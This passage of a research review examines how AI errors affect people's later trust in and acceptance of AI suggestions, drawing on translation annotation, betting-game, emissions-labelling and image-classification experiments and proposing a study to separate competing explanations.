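Reviews of the wider literature also suggest that aversion to AI is modest and depends on the setting. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, puts consumers' average aversion at about a fifth of a standard deviation and argues that the resistance is often an artifact of how researchers study it. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another meta-analysis, in which people's preference depended on how capable they thought the AI was and whether the task seemed to call for personal treatment. Finding errors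 in a translation hardly calls for personal treatment, so annotators would judge the AI on capability, and missing a line of gibberish makes it look less capable. But these reviews mostly concern whether people prefer AI or humans, not how one error affects somebody already using an AI.

### An 11-point gap that mostly disappeared

Kovach and colleagues also looked at what participants did after the AI seemed to have made an obvious mistake. The study had no planted errors, so they defined a mistake from the participant's point of view. The participant had to be nearly certain (a probability of 10% or less, or 90% or more), the AI had to disagree, and the participant then had to move by no more than 5 points. The participant also had to have changed an earlier answer at least once, which excludes people who always ignored the AI. This happened 3,122 times, in about 5% of rounds.

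On the next face, participants changed their answer in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% of other cases. This 11-point gap is the same size as the one in the translation study, and it looks like a loss of trust.

Most of the fall in acceptance came from differences between participants. People who rarely listen to the AI are more likely to dismiss its advice in any given round and to ignore it in the next. Kovach and colleagues therefore adjusted for each participant's usual behaviour, the round, the new advice, and how that advice compared with the participant's first answer. The gap shrank from 11 points to 0.7, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). One of their two other measures, how far people moved towards the advice, still showed a small but statistically significant drop. They describe the evidence as mixed.

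The fall in the translation study would not necessarily vanish in the same way. Zouhar and colleagues chose where to put the errors, so being sceptical did not give an annotator more of them, and the same people contributed documents before and after each check, which makes their comparison better in that respect. The age-guessing AI also may not have been wrong when participants thought it was, and it made no errors as blatant as random words in a sentence. Even so, the age-guessing result is a good reason not to take a raw 11-point gap at face value until someone has compared each annotator with herself.

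### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The explanations differ most in what they imply for correct and false suggestions taken separately:

| Explanation | Correct suggestions | False suggestions | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or different documents | Same acceptance as in matched documents | Same acceptance as in matched documents | A similar fall around ungarbled items |
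| Revised belief | Lower acceptance in close calls | Lower acceptance in close calls | Lower estimates of the AI's accuracy |
| Closer checking | Little change | Clearly lower acceptance | Slower reading and more marks added |
| General distrust | Lower acceptance, even in clear cases | Lower acceptance | A smaller fall if a human made the mistake |

To test these explanations, researchers would first have experts decide which of the AI's highlights are right. Annotators would work through a series of documents. At randomly chosen points, the software would show either a document with an obvious AI error or the same document without the error, and everybody would then see the same next few documents. Researchers could then compare responses to the same documents with and without a preceding error, so differences between documents wouldn't affect the comparison. Long gaps between errors would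 keep the effect of one from overlapping with the effect of the next.

The researchers would calculate acceptance of correct and false suggestions separately in those next documents. They could also replace the gibberish with plausible mistakes in a random half of the cases, to see whether annotators were reacting to the AI or to the suspicion that someone was testing them. And they could tell a random half of the annotators that the highlights came from another translator, to see whether annotators judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake.

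The study would need about 290 false suggestions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their acceptance from 40% to 29%. If one highlight in five is false, that means about 1,450 highlights, or some 360 documents, per condition. The actual number would be higher because annotators differ so much from one another, and the money would be better spent on hiring more annotators than on giving each of them more to read.

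## How long the loss of trust lasts and how far it spreads: the betting experiments

The translators' acceptance of AI highlights seems to have recovered within a few documents. Dhuliawala and colleagues found a much slower recovery in the betting experiments that prompted the translation analysis. People who saw five misleading answers in a row were still betting less on the AI at the end of the game, up to 45 questions later. But players had little of the information an annotator uses to judge a suggestion, which may explain much of the difference.

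### How the game works

Dhuliawala and colleagues recruited 297 people online. Each played one game of 60 questions, which took 6.7 minutes on average. On each question, participants used the AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgment. The screen then showed whether the AI had been right, and they immediately won or lost the amount they had bet.

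The AI was simulated. The researchers first tried real trivia questions, but participants looked up the answers to earn more. The researchers then had ChatGPT write questions with made-up premises and a key fact missing. Nobody could know the answers to these, so the confidence figure was the only real clue participants had.

On a normal item, the computer made the answer right with a probability of 70%. It then drew a confidence figure at random, from 45% to 85% for a right answer and from 20% to 55% for a wrong one. Answers with confidence above 55% were therefore always right, and those below 45% were always wrong. The best strategy is to believe every answer with confidence of 45% or more. It fails only when a wrong answer has a figure between 45% and 55%, which happens on 0.3 × (10 ÷ 35), or 8.6%, of items, so it scores about 91%. The control group, which saw only normal items, scored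 about 90%, so its members learned the game about as well as anyone could.

A misleading item was either a wrong answer shown with 70% to 100% confidence or a right answer shown with 10% to 40% confidence. In the main experiment, 30 people saw 10 normal items, then 5 confident wrong answers, then 45 normal items. Another 40 people saw 5 underconfident right answers instead of the confident wrong ones, and 39 people were in the control group.

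### After five confident wrong answers

People who had seen the confident wrong answers bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%.

The paper does not specify which items these averages cover. If they cover all 60, the accuracy gap overstates the lasting damage, because about 7 of the 11 points would come from the misleading items themselves, on which participants mostly bet wrongly. In a breakdown by stage, the same group scored 86% up to item 40 and 90% after that, while the control group scored 92% throughout.

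To measure the drop within each person, the researchers used an interrupted time series, fitting a line to each person's bets and estimating how far it jumps after the misleading items. Slightly simplified, their equation is

bet(t) = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·after(t) + carry-over + ε(t)

Here *t* is the item number, and after(t) is 0 up to item 15 and 1 from item 16 on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the steady change per item and β₂ the jump. The carry-over terms are included because someone who has just bet high will probably do so again, and ε(t) is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of β₂ was −1.4 cents, so people bet about 1.4 cents less after the misleading answers than their earlier betting would predict.

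Because the method compares people with themselves, the result does not depend on whether one group was more cautious than another. But the equation represents the drop as a single permanent step, so β₂ cannot show whether the drop wears off. β₂ may also be slightly too small, because bets in the control group rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and the equation would partly treat that early rise as an upward jump at item 15.

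### Were participants wrong to stay wary?

Staying wary was partly reasonable. On normal items, about 26% of the AI's answers were both right and given with at least 70% confidence. A typical participant saw two or three of these in the first ten items, then five wrong answers at similar or higher confidence. By item 15, only about a third of the highly confident answers she had seen were right. That share would reach half after about nine more normal items and 74% by item 60. In the control group, it was 100% throughout.

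A participant who simply kept count would therefore trust confident answers less than the control group would for the whole game. She had no way to know that the bad stretch was over, or that there would never be another.

Keeping count does not explain why the bets stayed flat, though. Between items 24 and 60, the AI's record improved from half right to three quarters right, so a participant who kept count should have become more confident and bet more. But average bets were 5.4 cents up to item 40 and 5.3 cents afterwards. Some participants may have stopped revising their opinion of the AI, or decided that a system that had failed so badly once could do so again.

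### From one wrong answer to nine

Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated the experiment with blocks of one, three, seven and nine confident wrong answers, with 27 to 39 people in each group. This table includes only earnings from about item 19 onward, by which point every block had ended.

| Wrong answers in the block | Jump in bets (β₂) | Bet up to item 40 | Bet after item 40 | Correct judgments up to item 40 | Correct judgments after item 40 | Earned per item |
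|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

The drop after one wrong answer was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The drop was largest after five, and longer blocks did not lower bets any further. Judgments did get worse with longer blocks, falling to 72% correct after nine wrong answers. They partly recovered later in the three groups with the longest blocks, but bets hardly moved. (The groups are small, so the odd reversal, such as the three-answer group earning more than the one-answer group, is probably noise.)

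After a block of wrong answers, people earned less than the control group, partly because they bet less and partly because they judged the AI less accurately. Someone who bets *b* cents and is right with probability *a* earns about b × (2a − 1) cents per item, since a loss costs as much as a win pays. For the group with five wrong answers, this gives 4.1 cents, close to the actual 4.0. About 70% of that group's shortfall comes from smaller bets and the rest from worse judgments. After nine wrong answers, about two thirds comes from worse judgments.

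Even the control group bet cautiously. Someone who is right nine times out of ten and doesn't mind risk should bet all 10 cents every time, which would earn about 8 cents per item. So a bet reflects a person's willingness to take risks as well as their trust in the AI, and a run of losses could reduce both.

### Right answers with low confidence

Underconfident right answers lowered bets significantly, though less than confident wrong ones did. They reduced earnings nearly as much as confident wrong answers. The researchers fitted a straight line to each group's accumulated winnings after item 15 and found slopes of 5.2 cents per item for the control group, 4.2 after underconfident right answers and 4.0 after confident wrong ones.

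People did worse after watching the AI get five answers right because low confidence had previously meant that an answer was wrong and now meant the opposite, so they lost their only guide. Much of the damage in these experiments may therefore be to people's trust in the confidence figure rather than in the AI's ability. This could not have happened to the translators, who had no confidence figure.

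### Spread to other kinds of question

In a further experiment, 62 people answered a mix of mathematics and trivia questions, each labelled by type. Half of them saw confident wrong answers only in mathematics, and half only in trivia. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with errors and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over. Participants still distinguished between the types to some extent, betting 5.0 cents on the affected type and 5.4 cents on the other.

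Such spread also happens between quite different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for grammar checking (where it was right 30% of the time), travel planning (60%) and questions about pictures (90%), in random order. People who finished a task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate began the next one expecting about 3 points more. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task, which chance had determined, also predicted what people expected in the next one, so the effect is not just due to some people being more trusting than others.

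An experiment by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, comes closer to what annotators do. Their 300 participants saw pictures of shapes or animals with the AI's label for each, and said whether the label was accurate. Some pictures showed familiar things, such as a rectangle or a cat, and others showed invented shapes or obscure animals, whose labels participants could not check. When the AI started to make mistakes on the familiar pictures, participants also agreed with it less on the unfamiliar ones.

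A translator who sees the AI overlook a line of gibberish could reason the same way. She can't always tell whether a debatable highlight is right, so she judges the AI by the cases where she is sure.

### How much the past tells us about the next bet

Dhuliawala and colleagues also trained models to predict how much participants would bet. Predicting the same bet every time was off by 3.2 cents on average. A model given only the AI's current confidence was off by 2.9 cents, and adding a summary of the participant's past behaviour reduced the error to 2.0 cents. A recurrent network, which processes the whole game in order and can retain particular events, was the most accurate, with an error of 1.8 cents.

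The researchers conclude that history is key to predicting trust. The most useful piece of history was the participant's average bet so far, which accounted for 63% of the predictive weight in one model, compared with 31% for the AI's confidence. Some people bet more than others, and a model can learn this without any data on the AI's past mistakes. The recurrent network was the model best suited to detecting the effect of particular events, but it improved the prediction by only another 0.2 cents.

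History mattered even less for whether participants agreed with the AI, which is the closest the game comes to accepting a suggestion. Confidence alone predicted whether they agreed 82% of the time. A summary of past behaviour raised that to 83%, and the recurrent network raised it to 85%. So the lasting effects in this game appear mainly in how much people bet, a choice annotators don't make when they keep or delete a highlight.

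### Learning the right answer

Unlike annotators, players of the betting game always learned whether the AI had been right. Experiments that vary this feedback suggest that it matters a great deal.

The clearest test comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In its third experiment, 420 students answered puzzles about science, logic and probability, then reconsidered five of them with an AI's help. On each of the first four, the AI argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with the others. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each puzzle. Some talked to the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows how many adopted the AI's wrong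 answer on the last puzzle.

| | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students got feedback, they relied far less on an AI that had been wrong, but when they got none, the AI's record made no significant difference. This was true even for the one-line hints, which resemble an error highlight more than a conversation does.

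Jones and colleagues argue that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they see evidence of mistakes, rather than building trust up from a low level. Their second experiment, which gave no feedback, fits this well because about 90% of students were persuaded on the last puzzle whatever the AI's record. The third fits less well because students who learned that the AI had been right were persuaded more often than those who learned nothing (67% against 38%).

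*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier experiments, with 1,511 participants in total, in which people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made a first estimate, saw an AI's prediction and could then revise their own. Feedback on the outcomes increased how far they moved towards the AI's predictions by about 0.3 standard deviations, probably because the AI was usually better than they were. But participants who got feedback relied on the AI less for the next couple when following it had just made their prediction worse. Participants without feedback did not show this effect. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it covers only the next couple, so it can't show how long the effect lasted.

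In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) directly studied misleading confidence figures. Their AI was right about where a photograph came from 70% of the time but showed an average confidence of either 60% or 80%. Only 29% of participants noticed the mismatch in the 60% condition, and 26% in the 80% condition. In a second experiment, participants received feedback, and these figures rose to 76% and 74%. These participants also rated the AI's predictions as less trustworthy than participants without feedback had. However, the researchers also told them that the AI was overconfident or underconfident, so the differences can't be attributed to feedback alone.

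Annotators can react to errors without feedback if they recognize the errors themselves. Participants in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues got no feedback, but they could see that a rectangle was not a circle. Clinicians in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings before learning that they were incorrect. Expertise can take the place of feedback, as when a translator recognizes that "squirrels are never" is wrong.

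Expertise could also speed up recovery. A translator can read the next sentence and see that the highlight is right, whereas a player of the betting game can only wait for the AI's record to improve.

### A block of errors or scattered ones

The players saw the errors one after another, whereas the translators saw garbled items scattered among ordinary segments. A run of errors gives people a better reason to think that the system has broken down. A single garbled sentence is more like the single confident wrong answer in the betting game, which had no clear effect on bets.

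None of these experiments on people compares consecutive errors with the same number of errors spread out. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) makes this comparison with language models that decide how closely to check a partner's work. For one model, Sonnet, two failures in a row raised suspicion more than twice as much as two failures far apart (0.573 against 0.237 on the paper's measure). Two failures far apart had about the same effect as a single failure. This is only a loose parallel, because language models may not respond to failure as people do.

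### Recovery in other experiments

Trust recovered much faster in *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), in which 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after getting an AI's advice. An occasional error lowered their trust ratings, but the ratings soon recovered. If their reliance on the AI dropped at all, it recovered too. The AI otherwise performed well, so the experiment is closer to a test of a single bad answer than of a block of five.

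In a study by Pareek and colleagues, the AI's accuracy went from high to low and back to high, but the return to high accuracy only partly restored participants' trust. Telling participants that the model had been updated raised trust above its starting level. An apology from the AI also helped, while a denial that it was at fault was the least effective response. An annotation team that has fixed a fault in its AI would probably benefit from announcing the fix.

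Biswas and colleagues found that participants revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that, after feedback, 67% of the estimates did not change from one item to the next. When estimates did change, they changed by about as much as Bayes' rule suggests. Larger surprises made a change more likely, so someone who expects the AI to be right 80% of the time should lose trust more readily than she gains it, because a failure surprises her more than a success. Some estimates may have stayed the same only because participants rounded them or did not bother to move a slider.

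Studies with professionals and longer tasks have mixed results. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, licensed pharmacists checking pills reacted more to the AI's failures than to its successes, but their trust stabilized with repeated use. Clinicians who reviewed 21 cases lost trust over one series of cases but not over another. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) found that trust dropped substantially after a single error in financial advice, but three rounds are too few to show how long the drop lasts. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of the field, finds conflicting results on the timing of errors and calls for longer studies. None of these studies repeats the betting game, so the evidence that trust recovers slowly in that game still comes from groups of about 30 people playing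 for a few minutes.

Trust and behaviour can also recover at different speeds. *Interacting with fallible AI* followed people before, during and after a run of AI errors. In the last phase, their joint performance with the AI and their self-reported reliance were back at the initial level, but their trust ratings were not. The translators too may still have trusted the AI less, even though they were keeping its highlights at their usual rate by the next check.

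## Which errors lower later acceptance: number, timing and difficulty

One garbled sentence seems to have made translators reject more of the AI's highlights, at least for a few documents. Beck and colleagues gave annotators a much worse first impression of the AI by starting with three wrong suggestions in a row, but found no meaningful change in how the annotators handled the remaining suggestions. Their experiment had 2,784 annotators, far too many to dismiss the result as noise.

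### Three wrong suggestions at the start

Each annotator checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company emissions reports. The researchers had written these suggestions by hand to control which were wrong and how. The same three tables always came first, and their suggestions were all correct for about half of the annotators and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven tables came in random order, with the same four wrong suggestions and three correct ones for everyone.

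The researchers scored the annotators on only the last seven of the ten tables. They calculated accuracy (the share of suggestions the annotator handled correctly), how often the annotator marked a suggestion as wrong, and the rates of overcorrection on the three right suggestions and undercorrection on the four wrong ones.

This design avoids two weaknesses of the translation study, because both groups saw identical later items and the researchers knew the right answers.

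None of the four measures differed meaningfully between the groups. Annotators who started with three errors rejected slightly more correct suggestions, but Beck and colleagues think this may be due to chance. The result held when they excluded people who had given the same answer ten times, and when they adjusted for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent. They reach the same conclusion in the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026.

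If the groups were equal in size, each made about 9,700 decisions on the later tables. Because one person's decisions resemble each other, the researchers inflated the variance by 25% when planning the study. On that assumption, a difference in acceptance of about 1.6 percentage points would have been statistically significant, so a lasting fall as large as the translators' 11 points would have been easy to detect.

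The study could have missed a brief fall, though. If acceptance dropped by 11 points on the fourth table and returned to normal on the fifth, the average over all seven tables would drop by only 1.6 points, which is at the limit of what the study could detect. Looking at the fourth table alone would show whether this happened, but the annotation tool did not record the order in which each person saw the tables. The translators' acceptance had apparently recovered within a few documents, so the two results may not conflict.

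### Firm beliefs, careful checking or unnoticed errors

Beck and colleagues give two possible explanations for their result. Annotators may have arrived with beliefs about AI that were too firm for three suggestions to change, or they may have been thorough and judged each suggestion afresh, regardless of the AI's earlier record. The researchers later lean towards the second explanation because some annotators wrote to them about how motivated they were, many spent longer on a table than expected, and accuracy varied a great deal from table to table, which would not happen if people were just clicking through.

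The experiment's other results bear on both readings. A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more of the wrong suggestions. They also rejected more of the right ones, but were more accurate overall. Attitude was the strongest predictor of performance that the researchers found. General opinions that people brought with them therefore went along with their acceptance of suggestions, while three errors during the task did not, which fits the idea of firm beliefs. (It is only a correlation, and sceptical people may simply be more careful.)

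Half of the annotators also had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. Their accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct ones. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the other annotators, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. This counts against thoroughness as a full explanation, because someone who judges each suggestion purely on its merits should not accept more of them when rejecting takes extra typing.

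A third possibility is that many annotators never recognised the early errors. The paper describes no feedback during the task, so they had only their own reading of the tables to go by. How often they caught an error depended on its type:

| Type of error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks the annotation rules | 31% |

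Beck and colleagues do not specify which error types came first. If the first three errors included one from each row, annotators would have caught 1.9 of them on average. Only about 20% would have caught all three, but nearly all would have caught at least one. The early errors therefore probably had a weaker effect because annotators missed some of them, but it is unlikely that they had no effect.

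An annotator who rejects a figure also can't be sure she was right. She may blame a confusing table or herself rather than the AI. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never learned the correct answers relied on an AI with a bad record about as much as on one with a good record. Earlier work by Lu and Yin, summarised by Biswas and colleagues, suggests that people with little feedback use rules of thumb, which can make them rely on an AI too much or too little.

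The later tables may also have diluted the first impression, since four of those seven suggestions were wrong for everybody. Someone who noticed every error would have seen the AI get either all or none of the first three tables right. By the end, the AI would have been right on six or three of the ten tables, respectively. That is still a large gap, so dilution alone does not explain why the groups behaved alike.

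### More errors, lower bids

The number of errors clearly mattered when people saw for certain whether the AI had succeeded. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. For each attempt, participants looked at the prompt and a sketch of the intended diagram, predicted whether the tool would get it right, and then saw the outcome. The tool failed one, three or five times out of ten, and participants saw its score again on a summary screen. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing their own prompts and earning $0.50 if it succeeded. They saw none of the new results until the end, so they could base their bids only on the ten attempts they had watched.

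| Failures in ten attempts | Success rate × $0.50 | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Both drops were statistically significant on the planned one-sided tests, but the drop between three and five failures would narrowly miss significance on a two-sided test.

People reacted less than the tool's record seems to justify. Four extra failures lowered the value of the chance, based on past performance, by 20 cents, but lowered the average bid by only 6 cents. Part of this may be sensible, because participants would be writing their own prompts and may have doubted those as much as the tool. People who had seen a single failure also bid far below $0.45. Every group saw at least one failure, so we don't know what people would have bid after a perfect record, or whether the first failure caused most of the drop. The effect of that first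 error matters most for annotators who have just seen an otherwise decent AI make a mistake.

In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues had 123 students discuss four puzzles with an AI that was right on all four, on two or on none. The students learned the correct answer after each puzzle. On a fifth puzzle, the AI always disagreed with the student's first answer. Its answer was adopted by 95% of students who had seen it get all four right, 80% of those who had seen it get two right and 61% of those who had seen it get none right. With about 40 students per group, only the difference between 95% and 61% was statistically clear on this measure. Most students adopted the AI's answer even after it had been wrong four times, perhaps because the researchers had chosen a fifth puzzle on which the student was unsure.

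In the betting game, too, bets fell further as the run of wrong answers grew from one to five. People in all three experiments learned the outcome every time, whereas Beck and colleagues' annotators did not, and three errors did not change the annotators' later decisions.

### Errors on easy tasks

Anthis and colleagues expected an AI to look worse when it failed at something easy than when it failed at something hard, partly because people in earlier research had judged a model less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks described as easy. They therefore placed the tool's failures either on the simplest diagrams, such as three boxes in a row, or on the most complex, with seven boxes and a fork.

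Average bids were $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference was about 1 cent and not significant. The margin of error was about 2 cents either way, which rules out a large difference but not a modest one. Easy failures could have lowered bids by up to 3 cents more than hard ones, about as much as two additional failures did.

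Some results do suggest that easy mistakes mattered. Before and after the task, participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, and these ratings changed less favourably when the AI had failed on easy diagrams. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures also bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers found this second pattern by searching many subgroups, so it needs confirming, even though they corrected for the number of comparisons.

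Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can tolerate an AI that is bad at easy things as long as they can tell which things it is bad at. Failures confined to the simplest diagrams form a clear pattern, which a participant could take into account when deciding how much to bid. The researchers propose testing this with randomly scattered failures, which they expect to deter people more.

If they are right, a translator should mind a string of similar mistakes less than a few baffling ones. A translation AI that leaves "squirrels are never" unmarked has made a mistake that is both baffling and far more glaring than an error on a three-box diagram. The lack of a clear difference between easy and hard diagrams is therefore weak evidence about how people react to missed gibberish.

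### Severe errors and late errors

Errors also differ in how much harm they could do. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people play either a military operator looking for threats or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful content. Each person saw 14 images with an AI's classification, said whether they agreed, and then learned the right answer. The AI made at most one mistake, always a false alarm in which it flagged a harmless image as dangerous. The mistake came on the first image, on the last or at a random point in between. A separate group of 117 people had judged beforehand which false alarms would be severe.

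At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5:

| | No error | Error on first image | Error at random point | Error on last image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.40 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| Minor | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 |

Minor false alarms had no visible effect, regardless of when they occurred. A severe false alarm lowered trust by about 0.7 points if it was the last thing participants saw, and by about 0.4 if it was the first. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

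Freel and colleagues attribute the difference to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight. They also point out that a late error leaves the AI no chance to regain trust. Everyone rated the AI after the fourteenth image, so people who saw the error first had seen 13 correct classifications since. If these rebuilt trust, the table suggests that they restored roughly 40% of what the error had cut.

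The evidence that the timing of an error matters is weaker than the evidence that its severity matters. The two groups that saw no errors still differed by 0.14 points, which gives an idea of the noise. Each average comes from about 45 people, so the 0.26-point gap between an early and a late severe error is only about twice its standard error. When the researchers left out the no-error groups, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

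They also conclude that late, severe errors are especially damaging in the military setting, because individual groups differed significantly only there. But their direct test showed no significant difference between the military and moderation settings in the combined effect of timing and severity (p = 0.58). It would be safer to assume that moderators react like military operators until a larger study shows otherwise.

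Participants also agreed or disagreed with each classification, but the paper does not report whether they agreed less often after a mistake. Participants who saw the mistake on the last image had no later decision to make.

The results still suggest why the emissions annotators carried on as before. A wrong figure from a company report harms nobody present, so it probably resembles Freel and colleagues' minor errors, which left trust unchanged even immediately afterwards. The garbled sentence, by contrast, was a major error under the translators' own guidelines. This explanation assumes that annotators think of severity in these terms, which is a guess because nobody has varied severity in an annotation task and then counted how many suggestions annotators accepted.

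### Better and worse assistants in 2021

Before large language models became the usual source of suggestions, two labelling studies varied the assistant's quality over a whole task to test whether people rely less on an assistant that makes more errors. Neither study focused on how people respond immediately after an error.

In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues asked 54 online workers to sort a phone company's customer questions into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints". Workers got feedback on 21 practice questions and none on the 79 that counted. One group had no AI help. The others saw a ranked list of likely labels from either a weak assistant, whose top label was right 44% of the time, or a strong one, whose top label was right 59% of the time.

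Workers were about as accurate with the weak assistant (79%) as with the strong one (78%), and more accurate with either than without AI (72%). They chose the weak assistant's top label on 45% of questions and the strong assistant's on 64%. When the top label was wrong, they followed the weak assistant 11% of the time and the strong one 26%.

The formula for the acceptance rate given earlier, A = p·c + (1 − p)·w, gives a figure that the researchers did not report, the acceptance of right labels (*c*):

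- weak assistant: 0.45 = 0.44c + 0.56 × 0.11, so c ≈ 0.88
- strong assistant: 0.64 = 0.59c + 0.41 × 0.26, so c ≈ 0.90

Workers accepted 45% of the weak assistant's labels and 64% of the stronger assistant's. About 10 points of this 19-point gap arise because the weak assistant suggested fewer correct labels. Nearly all of the rest arises because workers accepted a smaller share of its wrong labels. They accepted correct labels from the two assistants at almost the same rate.

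Workers may have rejected the weak assistant's wrong labels more often because they distrusted it. Desmond and colleagues suggest that it often showed high confidence in wrong labels, which may have made workers scrutinise it more. But its errors may also have been easier to spot, because the two assistants were wrong about different questions. The strong assistant's mistakes were probably on the hardest questions, where workers struggled too. The weak assistant presumably got easier ones wrong as well, and workers could reject those labels without distrusting the assistant. Comparing only the questions that both assistants got wrong would separate the two explanations, though the result might not be clear with fewer than 20 workers per group.

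In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians, most of them still in medical school, to mark the medical terms in doctors' notes and link each to the right entry in a vocabulary of over 400,000 concepts. Linking terms correctly takes expertise because "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

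In the first stage, clinicians highlighted a term and saw ten recommended labels, with the option of searching for another. For one group, the researchers secretly removed the right label from some of the lists, so that it appeared 73% of the time instead of 83%. If errors bred general distrust, this group should have searched more often even when the right label was on the list. It did not:

| | Right label on both groups' lists | Right label on neither list | Right label removed for one group |
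|---|---|---|---|
| Searched, normal lists | 17% | 85% | 15% |
| Searched, worsened lists | 17% | 82% | 73% |

Clinicians seem to have learned which kinds of term the tool handled well. They searched less often when the tool failed on a term they expected it to know (73%) than when it failed on one they expected it to miss (82%). They found and labelled 53% of the terms correctly when the failure was unexpected, compared with 76% for the other groups. An unexpected error can alarm people only if they notice it, and the clinicians' expectations made these errors harder to notice.

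In the second stage, as in the translators' work, the highlights and labels were already filled in. One group also received some plainly wrong highlights, such as "sister" marked as a medical term and a phrase spanning two sentences. These errors did not make the group warier of the labels. Its typical member accepted 20% of the wrong labels on properly highlighted terms, about the same as in the other groups. Clinicians who received suggestions accepted more than 99% of the entirely correct ones.

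The groups in this stage had about five members each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The clinicians had also practised, with feedback, on examples containing the same proportion of errors as the real notes, so errors surprised them less. On average they kept a third of the wrong highlights, which means they did not recognise many of the errors.

Annotators may be even more likely to overlook terms that the AI failed to mark. Clinicians who saw suggestions marked 58% of the terms the AI had missed, compared with 74% for those who worked without suggestions. Yet in the exit survey they all thought the suggestions had made such terms easier to mark. Annotators can't be relied on to notice an omission unless it is glaring, and they can't hold it against the AI if they don't notice it.

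### What might reconcile the results

| Task | How people learned of errors | Measure | Effect of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation highlights | Their own reading | Acceptance in the next document | 11-point fall |
| Emissions figures | Their own reading | Acceptance over the next seven tables | No meaningful change |
| Diagrams | Saw every outcome | Bids | About 3 cents lower for every two errors |
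| Flagged images | Saw every answer | Trust rating | Lower only after severe errors |
| Customer questions | Practice feedback, then their own reading | Acceptance throughout | Fewer wrong labels followed |
| Clinical notes | Practice feedback, then their own reading | Searches and acceptance throughout | No general distrust |

Feedback is the best-supported explanation, because Jones and colleagues varied it within one experiment and found that it determined whether the AI's record mattered. It cannot be the full explanation, since the translators had no feedback either. But they could recognise the garbled text themselves, whereas a crowdworker who doubts an emissions figure has less information to judge it by.

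The results for translators and emissions annotators could also differ because the studies measured acceptance over different periods, even if both groups react to errors in the same way. One study measured acceptance on the next document, and the other averaged it over seven tables. Freel and colleagues' trust ratings fit this explanation, since they were lowest straight after a severe error.

The results also depend on the measure, as they did in the betting game. In the diagram experiment, failures on easy tasks affected people's expectations of AI more clearly than their bids.

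The number of errors does not explain why the results differ, because three errors had no measurable effect on the emissions annotators, while a single garbled sentence seems to have affected the translators. Expertise, the severity of the error and how surprising it is could each explain the difference, but these are guesses until someone varies them in an annotation task.

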